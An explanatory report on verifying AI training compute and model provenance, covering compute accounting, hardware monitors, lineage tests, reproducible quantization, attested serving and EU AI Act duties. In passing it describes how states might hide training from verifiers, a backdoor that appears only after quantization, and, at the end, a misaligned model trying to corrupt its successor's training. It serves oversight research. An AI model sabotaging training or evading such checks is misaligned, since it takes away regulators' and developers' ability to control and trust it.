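`10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours`

The state's certificates cover 6.5 million, leaving 0.7 million unexplained. If each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the missing hours could supply:

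`700,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations`

The gap doesn't prove that the state cheated, because chips break down and stand idle between jobs. The verifier can conclude that any undeclared work in this data centre was probably no larger than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the same gap every month would add up to 10²⁵ in ten months, so the verifier has to keep a running total.

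Electricity records could narrow the gap. If they show that the chips were switched off for 500,000 of the missing hours, the chips could have done only about 3 × 10²³ operations in the remaining 200,000. But the assumed speed may be too low. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips can run at anything from below 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed. At 90% of a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could have done about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the missing 700,000 hours.

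The verifier also has to ask whether the certified jobs needed all the time they claimed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one chip-hour supplies 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the certificates describe jobs totalling 8 × 10²⁴ operations, an efficient developer would have needed:

`8 × 10²⁴ / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours`

The developer must then explain another 0.9 million hours. An honest developer with slow software would fail this test, so Baker and colleagues suggest basing it on speeds that developers achieve in practice and helping slow developers reach those speeds.

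Verifiers could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses fast measurements of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a recent AI chip. The recordings include training hidden within declared work for users, the case a treaty verifier would most want to detect. Precision will be hard to achieve across a whole data centre. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

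Small errors matter more as the number of chips grows. For a million chips running for a year, an uncertainty of 2% amounts to:

`1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 2% × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations`

A cheater would have to combine small amounts of unaccounted time on many chips, but the total is enough to train a frontier model. Compute accounting is therefore much more convincing for one data centre than for a country with millions of chips.

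*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes tests meant to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model, even if the training algorithm is designed to evade detection. These tests could also shrink the unexplained total. A company could answer users' requests without certifying each one, and the verifier could leave those chips out of the total. This would suit a ban on large training runs but not rules about how people use a model, since the proof is meant to keep that use private.

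### Chips that the verifier did not make

All chip-signed certificates depend on the chip's security, and enclaves in commercial use have a poor security record. A rival state also may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

The verifier could take a random sample of chips apart, scan them layer by layer and compare the result with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. The scan also destroys the chip (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*), so the verifier cannot examine the chips that stay in use as thoroughly. In nuclear arms control, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

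Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of about 20 million frontier AI chips now in the world. Replacing them all at the same price would cost about $600 billion.

Ansari replies that treaty hardware does not have to be unbreakable. It may be enough for tampering to leave visible signs, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. A state would need to alter many chips to hide a large run, and inspectors would have to find only one. This is a good answer to physical tampering, but it does not address a weakness that the manufacturer built into every chip.

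### Disguised data and models

A secure chip can sign a truthful certificate for a job even when its contents are disguised. The declared data may carry hidden information, or the code may do something other than ordinary training. Baker and colleagues list the identification of deliberately disguised weights and data as one of the main unsolved problems for on-chip certificates.

They suggest several ways to make disguise harder. Developers could show where a random sample of the data came from, for example by giving its position in an old public dataset. Verifiers could compare word frequencies with those of normal text, or have an AI model inspect the data and code. They could also require training code to follow a fixed form:

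`new weights = old weights + update(slopes calculated so far)`

The slopes are gradients of the loss, and the update rule has to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters. Most common training algorithms fit this form. The restriction leaves little room for unusual behaviour in the update, so inspectors can concentrate on the code that runs the model and calculates the loss.

Baker and colleagues say that these checks can strengthen other evidence but cannot verify an agreement on their own. If the records were stored, a verifier could test them again when better methods become available, so a state planning to cheat would have to worry about future tests as well as present ones.

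### Moving the checks to separate hardware

An AI chip's designers have to put speed first, but a separate monitoring device can be simple, slow and open to inspection by both sides. Baker and colleagues therefore propose network taps and power sensors outside the chip, together with small clusters for replaying declared jobs. States could add these to chips they already own. But the devices have to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, which leaves larger errors. For the best precision, a country might need one device per chip, or millions in total.

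*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors it. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, sees the data and instructions that pass, and signs statements about them. The processors in a cluster can combine their records into one claim, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and can disable the chip.

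How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement. For checking past work, the enclosure only has to prevent states from tampering with many devices unnoticed. If a state promises not to do something in future, the enclosure also has to disable the chip before anyone can get round the rules.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to build such a system:

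| Version | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Needs the chip maker's help and years of preparation |
| Added to existing chips | Faster, with less help from the chip maker | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Firmware update | No new hardware | Relies on the chip's existing security |
| Software on the server's main processor | Easiest for outsiders to develop | Relies on existing enclaves |

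They favour replacing the network card, which handles the data that chips send to other servers. The verifier would then not have to trust the AI chip's own records of its work, and a company other than the chip maker might be able to build the card.

### Capturing the evidence first and judging it later

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, describes a system with no chip that both sides have to trust. The system separates capturing evidence from judging it.

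Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, without interpreting it. The hashes go to the verifier, and the data stays with the state that owns the servers. Because the taps record all the traffic, the state cannot leave out a job. The state also provides a list matching hashes to jobs, but the verifier does not have to trust the list.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The state feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own facility, where each side has its own computer. Both computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the job and test it against the agreed rules. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree. Glass splitters give each side a copy of every outgoing message, so neither can send anything secretly. The splitters contain no electronics, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

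The taps do not capture the calculations inside a group of servers. Cankaya therefore adds optional checks of the chips' memory, and accounting for the resources used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to capture the traffic. It leaves others to decide whether the recorded jobs comply with an agreement, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

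As with Peigné and colleagues' design, hardware faults could make an honestly reported job fail to match its record. A state could dismiss real evidence of cheating as a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal rate of faults in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches beyond that rate.

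### Chips outside the agreement

Taps and certificates reveal nothing about a data centre the verifier has never found. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known facilities. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, a hidden data centre just under that size could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is more than 100 times the computation left unexplained in the worked example, and about 13 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

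Sales records help, but they have gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. If states tracked all new production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Old chips also become less useful. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being used for frontier training 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, but this assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. Under a treaty that froze the size of training runs, hidden chips would stay useful for longer.

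Baker and colleagues would therefore also use intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credited 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper credited 1,254, so a secret project of that kind would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that fewer people could be needed as AI takes over more of the research.

### How soon the hardware could be ready

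Published estimates range from weeks to nearly eight years, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Hardware | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years until it displaces older chips in frontier development |
| Ansari | On-chip counting of operations | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Harack and colleagues | New features on AI chips | Several years |
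| Harack and colleagues | Separate monitoring devices | Perhaps only several months of focused work |
| Cankaya | Taps and isolated computers added to existing data centres | "weeks or months, not years" |

Estimates of how long new chips would take are fairly close. Ansari's figures, which come from earlier research, add up to 5.5–8 years. Petrie and Aarne count from the day a chip maker starts work, so a company that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Their design goal was deployment in 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade. New chips can no longer meet that goal, since changing the leading designs alone would take one to four years.

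The shorter estimates are less certain. Cankaya's is a design requirement, not a forecast. Harack and colleagues say that monitoring devices might take only months to design, build and deploy, but that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of recording network traffic at scale. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres as a whole today, but could after five years of serious effort.

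A trial with added devices in one or two data centres could probably start well before any new chip is ready and would test the estimates of cost and error. Extending it to a whole country would take longer, because the verifier would also need a reliable count of that country's chips. Ansari warns against waiting too long, because tracking chips is practical only while a few companies make nearly all of them, and that may no longer be true by the time the hardware is developed.

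## Linking a certificate to the model that is released and served

A training certificate applies to the exact weights that training produced, but most people run a different file. Other companies often fine-tune, combine or compress the weights before people run them, and every change produces a new hash.

In a hypothetical release, an AI developer called Alder trains a base model with 8 billion parameters and gets a certificate that the model was trained only on a licensed dataset. Birch, a legal-software firm, fine-tunes the model on court judgments. Cedar, a small company, merges Birch's model with a Spanish-language version of the same base, compresses the result to 4 bits and uploads it to a model hub. Dogwood, a cloud company, downloads the file and sells online access to the model.

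| Step | Hash of the model | What Alder's certificate still proves | Who could certify the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder trains the base | `7c1e` | How Alder made these weights | Alder, its hardware or an auditor |
| Birch fine-tunes it | `9b04` | The origin of Birch's starting weights | Birch, or the platform that ran the job |
| Cedar merges two models | `e2d7` | The origin of the base that both share | Cedar, or anyone with both models and the recipe |
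| Cedar compresses the result | `51fa` | The same | Cedar, or anyone who can repeat the compression exactly |
| The hub stores the file | `51fa` | The same | The hub, after checking the hash |
| Dogwood serves the model | `51fa`, which customers cannot check | The same, if Dogwood proves that it runs this file | Dogwood's hardware |

Alder's certificate remains true at every step, but it names only `7c1e`. It helps someone who has `51fa` only if each step in between has a certificate that names both the step's input and its output.

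### What a derived model inherits

Birch's certificate could include a hash of Alder's, as the records in Atlas do. Cedar's certificate for the merge needs two parent certificates, so the chain branches. Balan and colleagues describe a similar chain of zero-knowledge proofs, in which each proof must take the committed output of the previous one as its input. In 2025 they knew of no system that did this from raw data through to a model's answers.

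Even in an unbroken chain, some claims about the base model do not carry over to its descendants. If Alder proved that its data excluded a certain book, Birch might still have added the book during fine-tuning, so every later training step needs its own proof of exclusion. Test scores do not carry over either, because they apply only to the file that was tested. A proof that Alder's data included the book does carry over, because every descendant comes from weights trained on that book.

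Computation adds up, but a verifier must count the shared base only once. Suppose Alder used 7 × 10²³ operations, Birch 10²¹, and the maker of the Spanish-language model 3 × 10²¹. The merged model's total is:

`7 × 10²³ + 1 × 10²¹ + 3 × 10²¹ = 7.04 × 10²³`

Adding the two parents' full totals would give almost twice as much.

Birch could also publish a LoRA adapter, a small file that users load alongside Alder's unchanged weights. The base file would keep the hash `7c1e` and pass every check, even though the adapter changes how the model behaves. A certificate for Birch's product therefore has to name both files.

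### When one certificate is missing

A merge is usually a weighted average. Cedar might take 60% of each weight from the legal model and 40% from the Spanish one. Anyone with both models and the recipe can repeat this calculation, so the merge itself is easy to check.

If the maker of the Spanish-language model never issued a certificate, a verifier could still trace the merged model to Alder through Birch, but could no longer conclude that all the training data was licensed, and the total for computation would only be a minimum. If Birch's certificate were missing instead, no hash would connect Cedar's model to Alder's by that route. Birch could sign a statement later, but it could not offer a replay of the run unless it had kept records.

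Published models often lack a record of the parent model they were built from. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent. Publishers may leave the parent-model field blank, and the hub does not verify what they enter.

Statistical tests can partly replace a missing link because derived weights usually still resemble their parents. *modelDNA* describes a way to recover the recipe of a merge from a sample of the weights. Suppose that at two positions the legal model has the values 1 and 2, the Spanish model has 3 and 0, and the merged model has 1.8 and 1.2:

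`0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8`
`0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2`

Only a 60:40 mixture fits both positions. With real models, the method finds the mixture that best fits many positions, and it needs to read only 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found, however, that independently trained language models share a pattern that might look like evidence of common descent, so its test separates that pattern from the traces specific to one model. A thief may also try to defeat such a test by removing weights from the stolen model or fine-tuning it several times, a case that *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers. Its defense requires a trusted authority that can examine the original model.

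*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match, which is sensible if the result could be used in court. A lineage test can suggest that Cedar's model descends from Alder's, but it cannot restore the lost claim about licensed data because it does not show what data the Spanish model was trained on.

### Recomputing a 4-bit model

Quantization compresses Cedar's model to about 4 bits per weight, which shrinks it from about 16 GB to about 5 GB, small enough for many laptops. It divides the weights into blocks and stores a small whole number for each weight and a scale for each block. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.31 and −0.58 are stored as 3 and −6, which become 0.3 and −0.6 when the model runs.

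Since the calculation has no random training steps, a verifier should be able to repeat it and compare hashes. A match would be much stronger evidence than Cedar's signature, which would be valid even if Cedar had inserted a backdoor into the file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether such checks are possible for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. The source material was available for 148, and 19 stated which version of the compression program the publisher had used. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and the format has no field for them. By comparison, automatic tests can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

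Those settings matter because of rounding. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only at the end. With three significant digits, the results can differ noticeably:

`separate: 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.61, then 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01`
`combined: 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 = 0.0088`

The compression program tries many scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. A tiny difference can make it choose another scale, which changes the file and therefore its hash.

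Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the publishers' descriptions alone. After they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model, seven of eight compressed files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five matched on ARM processors. In a separate test, one file from an older version of the program did not match.

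These obstacles look fixable. One compiler setting, which is not the program's default, produced identical files on every platform tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by the standard measure. Cedar would also have to publish its importance matrix, a file of statistics about which weights matter most, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate one exactly. Anyone could then use the setting and the matrix to check the compression without trusting Cedar.

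Accepting a close match instead would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences. In Cedar's model, that is 16 million weights. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

An exact match does not make the compressed model safe. Someone can design a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after compression. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which this kind of attack succeeded 88.7% of the time. The attack does not alter the compression step, so repeating that step produces the same harmful file. Safety tests therefore have to include the compressed model, `51fa`.

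### Checking a model behind an online service

A person who downloads Cedar's file can hash it, but Dogwood's customers see only the model's answers. Balan and colleagues warn that customers of such services may unknowingly get a model that is cheaper to run than the one they paid for. Dogwood could, for example, switch to a 2-bit version of its model during busy hours.

An enclave could let customers check:

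1. Dogwood starts approved serving software in the enclave, and the hardware records the software's hash.
2. The software loads the model, hashes it and creates a signing key that never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the software's hash and the matching public key.
4. A customer sends a question with a fresh random number.
5. The software signs a receipt containing the random number and the hashes of the question, the answer and the model.
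6. The customer checks the report and the receipt, then compares the model's hash with `51fa`.

Without the receipt, Dogwood could show customers a report from one machine and answer their questions on another. The random number stops it from reusing an old receipt.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such receipts. The proposal states that the model's hash in a receipt does not by itself prove that those weights produced the answer. The software could write `51fa` on every receipt while running something else, so someone has to inspect the software that the hardware reported. The first version covers only Amazon and Intel enclaves that protect the main processor. It forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that a GPU was running in its protected mode, which is a serious gap because large models usually run on GPUs.

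In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that none of the four vendors it examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock) offered hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs. It used documentation from 22 May, so it would have missed any product launched over the summer. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but none of the four offered attested execution through its model interface.

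Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. The signature lets their services recognise the reasoning when a customer sends it back, but it does not certify the whole answer or let an outsider check which weights produced that answer. Some image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E, attach signed labels that identify their pictures as AI-generated, but anyone relying on these labels has to trust the provider.

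### One to four years, counted from 2024

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof that the same model was trained, evaluated and deployed was one to four years away, which means between late 2025 and late 2028. Enclaves would hash the weights and code during evaluation and deployment. To connect these hashes to training, a verifier would replay parts of the training run and compare the final weights.

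They thought the method was nearly solved in principle but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. One obstacle they listed was that NVIDIA's protected mode worked with only one GPU at a time. That obstacle is smaller now, since researchers have measured the mode on eight GPUs.

*Beyond Training* is less optimistic. It places attested serving in a category roughly two to three years from use, and certificates for individual outputs in one that needs five to ten years of research. Five to ten years seems too long for a basic version of output certificates, since an enclave that already serves the model only needs to sign each answer, and Tsyrulnikov's proposal lists a reference implementation. Protecting large models spread across many GPUs could take longer. *Beyond Training* attributes the delay in attested serving to vendors' product decisions, so its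 timing may depend more on demand from customers or governments than on further research.

Comparing hashes would also fail in the invented release, because Alder trained `7c1e` and Dogwood serves `51fa`. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside evaluation and release. They suggest audit trails that could show whether one model is a slightly altered version of another. For a merged and compressed model, such a trail requires a certificate for every step.

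### Two formats for the chain

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for signed labels that record where a photograph came from and how it was edited. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same format to models and datasets. Each model has a signed manifest that lists its "ingredients" with their hashes. For Birch's model, the ingredients would be Alder's base and the court judgments. A released checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the training data, so users can trace several versions back to a common ancestor.

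Under the guidance, Birch could describe a LoRA adapter in use as a fine-tuned model with Alder's base as an ingredient, or describe the base and adapter as two models working together. The second is clearer to someone who does not know that an adapter needs a base, but C2PA has not yet published guidance on how to describe groups of models. The existing guidance also does not cover merging or quantization, though a manifest can list several ingredients.

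Sharif's proposal has a more detailed record for quantization. For Cedar's file, a shortened version would look like this:

```
{
  "attestation_type": "quantization",
  "source_weight_hash": "e2d7...",
  "quantization_method": "gguf-q4_k_m",
  "quantized_hash": "51fa...",
  "quantization_tool": "llama.cpp-b4567",
  "quantization_tool_hash": "83c0...",
  "layer_manifest": "(hashes and errors for each layer)"
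}
```

Liu and Tsai criticise this record because it leaves out the importance matrix. The program's hash identifies the program, but someone with a different computer cannot work out from the hash how to build an equivalent one. Sharif recommends rejecting files whose errors exceed a set limit, but a small targeted change could stay below that limit.

The two formats cover different parts of the chain:

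| Subject | C2PA | Sharif's March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model and new data as ingredients | No field for the parent model |
| Merging | Not discussed, but several ingredients are possible | No record type |
| Quantization | Not discussed | Hashes, program version and errors |
| Serving | Optional details about the environment | Hardware report and signing key |
| Individual outputs | Manifest that can include the model and prompt | Signature sent with each response |

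C2PA is better for describing a family tree of models, while Sharif covers compression and serving in more detail. Sharif's chain is linear, from training data to output, so Cedar could not use it to describe both parents of the merged model. Sharif also relies on the 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures whose security came into question in December 2026, and leaves post-quantum signatures to future versions.

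Sharif's document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and it is not a standard. The first version is dated 31 March 2026. Sharif replaced it on 27 August with a second version, which the IETF's directory still listed on 18 November. Drafts last six months at most, so the second version should expire in late February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

### Checks before release

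CoSAI recommends that hubs check signatures between upload and download, and that companies check a model after downloading it and again just before loading it. A hub could reject a model if its signature is invalid or if it contains files that aren't on the signed list. In the invented release, the hub would check Cedar's upload, and Dogwood would check the file before putting it into service.

Frequent updates make this harder. If Cedar corrects one line in the template that formats conversations, the file's hash changes even though the weights don't, because GGUF stores both in one file. If Cedar offers ten compressed versions, it needs ten new certificates. With a separate hash of the weights, a verifier could confirm that the correction did not affect them. Sharif's format provides such a hash, using a Merkle tree over the model's layers.

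If a model keeps learning from new data, certifying every update would be excessive, because nobody outside the company uses most of the intermediate weights. Recording the checkpoints that matter for releases, as C2PA does, is more practical. A company that updates its live service every night would have to issue certificates automatically and delay an update if its certificate could not be issued.

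Companies will also use different tools. Alder might sign with the OpenSSF format, Birch with C2PA and Dogwood with one of the other individual drafts. One such draft, from February 2026, defines its own fields for model parameters and training data (IETF, 2026). CoSAI suggests software that translates between formats. The original signature covers only the original text, so whoever translates a certificate has to sign the translation. Keeping the original alongside the translation would let a careful verifier avoid trusting the translator.

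A check can also stop honest releases. In Liu and Tsai's trial, a pipeline that recomputed the eight files on an ARM processor and blocked every mismatch would have rejected three, one of which also failed on x86. At a large hub, even a much lower error rate would cause trouble. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are malicious, and a test catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

`99,900 × 1% = 999 false alarms`

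Reviewers would face about ten false alarms for every real attack, which is a reason to treat a failed recomputation or a suspicious lineage test result as grounds for investigation. An invalid signature is different because it means the file or certificate has changed since signing, so a hub can reasonably block the model until the publisher fixes the problem.

Missing certificates are the hardest case, because most models on hubs lack them and hubs cannot block all of those models. CoSAI recommends keeping whatever partial verification is possible, so Dogwood's system might show that it had confirmed Alder's and Birch's steps but not the origin of the Spanish-language model. A hobbyist could use the model despite that warning, while a hospital might refuse it.

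If a hub blocks models with invalid certificates but only warns about models without one, an attacker can avoid the block by deleting the certificate. An individual IETF draft addresses the same weakness in online services by borrowing an idea from email security. A provider publishes a promise, under its own internet domain, to seal every response, so customers know something is wrong if a seal is missing. Model publishers could make the same promise about their releases. A hub could then block unsigned files from publishers that have promised to sign, and show a warning for unsigned files from those that haven't.

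## Regulation and audit: who would ask for certificates

Unlike a model hub, which can only refuse unsigned files, a government can require certificates from a company that runs its model only on its own servers. The European Union's AI Act is a useful test case because it already requires developers to report how much computation and what data they used in training.

### What the AI Act makes developers report

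The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. This documentation covers the type and origin of the training data, how they collected and filtered it, and the number of operations, time and energy used in training. They must also publish a summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

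Stricter duties apply once a model passes the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

The Commission enforces these duties, but nobody has to check the documentation before a model's release. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for fining these developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can be fined for supplying misleading information, among other grounds.

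Neither the Act as adopted nor the guidelines, summary template and code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 require cryptographic evidence about training. The Act does mention cryptographic methods, but for labelling AI-generated content. The voluntary code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it promise to protect their documentation from unintended alteration and to keep old versions for ten years. Putting a hash of each version in a transparency log would be an inexpensive way to keep that promise, and would show that a company had not rewritten its records after a complaint.

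### Which duties a certificate could support

| Duty | What a certificate could show | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission above 10²⁵ operations | That the total is above or below the threshold, if compute accounting covers all the developer's chips | Which activities count towards the total |
| Document computation and training time | The operations and hours in recorded runs | Whether the records include every relevant run |
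| Document the training data | That training used the files in a committed dataset | Whether the stated origin of each file is true |
| Publish a summary of training content | That the summary matches the committed dataset | Whether the summary is detailed enough |
| Follow a copyright policy | Which files the developer used, and when it committed to them | Whether the developer had the right to use them |
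| Evaluate the model and reduce risks | A score on a fixed test | Which tests matter and how much risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | Which model was running | What happened and how serious it was |
| Keep the model secure | Which software a server was running | Whether staff and procedures are trustworthy |

The public summary may be the easiest place to start. The Commission's template asks most developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. A program running inside an enclave could produce this list from the committed dataset, the same way Chantasantitam and colleagues certified simple statistics about secret data. Outsiders could then check the list without seeing the dataset.

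Developers now describe their training data in prose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the data for two Claude 4 models. The company lists public web pages, data from third parties, contractors' work, conversations from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. It also says its web crawler follows standard practice on robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid.

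Part of that last claim could be certified. If the crawler logged a hash of each site's robots.txt file when it visited, a publisher could later show what instructions it had posted and compare them with the pages in the dataset. But EU law also lets publishers reserve their rights by other machine-readable means, and a court may have to decide whether a particular notice counts. The court may also have to decide whether an old contract permits AI training, or whether the person who licensed a photograph owned it. A certificate can establish which files the developer used, but it can't settle these legal questions.

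### Counting to 10²⁵

Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, can do at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold would therefore take:

`10²⁵ / (1.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 53,000 chip-weeks`

That is about 5,300 chips running at full speed for ten weeks. In practice, chips run more slowly, so developers often have to estimate their average speed. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A certificate based on the operations in each recorded step would be more precise.

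The certificate would also have to cover the right activities. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, count pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning together. Suppose a developer's figures are:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

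A certificate that covered only pre-training would be accurate, but anyone who relied on it would put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training computation. They argue that repeated measurement is impractical because developers, often at different companies, fine-tune the same model many times. They also estimate that fine-tuning uses around 1% as much computation as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Their rule would make certificates simpler, but developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024, so leaving it out now would create a larger loophole.

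### Anthropic's undisclosed totals

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate the company's training computation, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

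It is also unclear from McCandlish's statement which models exceeded the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For each model that did, Anthropic could prove that its training compute was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing the exact figure. If compute accounting also ruled out unrecorded earlier runs, this proof would settle the disagreement between Anthropic and outside estimators.

A certificate would not settle how capable or dangerous the model is. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside that definition, and even a perfect certificate would only confirm that. Yet Anthropic says some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user sees the same problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring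 computation.

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why computation is an imperfect measure. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, and improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. With such improvements, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with:

`5 × 9 × 10²⁴ = 4.5 × 10²⁵`
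`20 × 9 × 10²⁴ = 1.8 × 10²⁶`

They recommend using a compute threshold only to decide which models deserve closer examination, because computation is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training starts. This is sensible, but the threshold has to be low enough to catch efficient models. The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

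OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, the model's error in predicting text before later training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, unlike a count of operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Liang and colleagues' zero-knowledge test could in principle certify a model's loss while keeping the weights secret. However, the largest model they timed had 13 billion parameters, and the companies would first have to agree on the test passages.

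Kaplan's charts also include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that required certificates only at release would have covered none of the three.

### The case for auditors inside the company

Unreleased models are one of the best reasons to prefer auditors with inside access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Safety also depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms.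 An outsider who only tests the finished model or checks the hash of its weights will miss these things.

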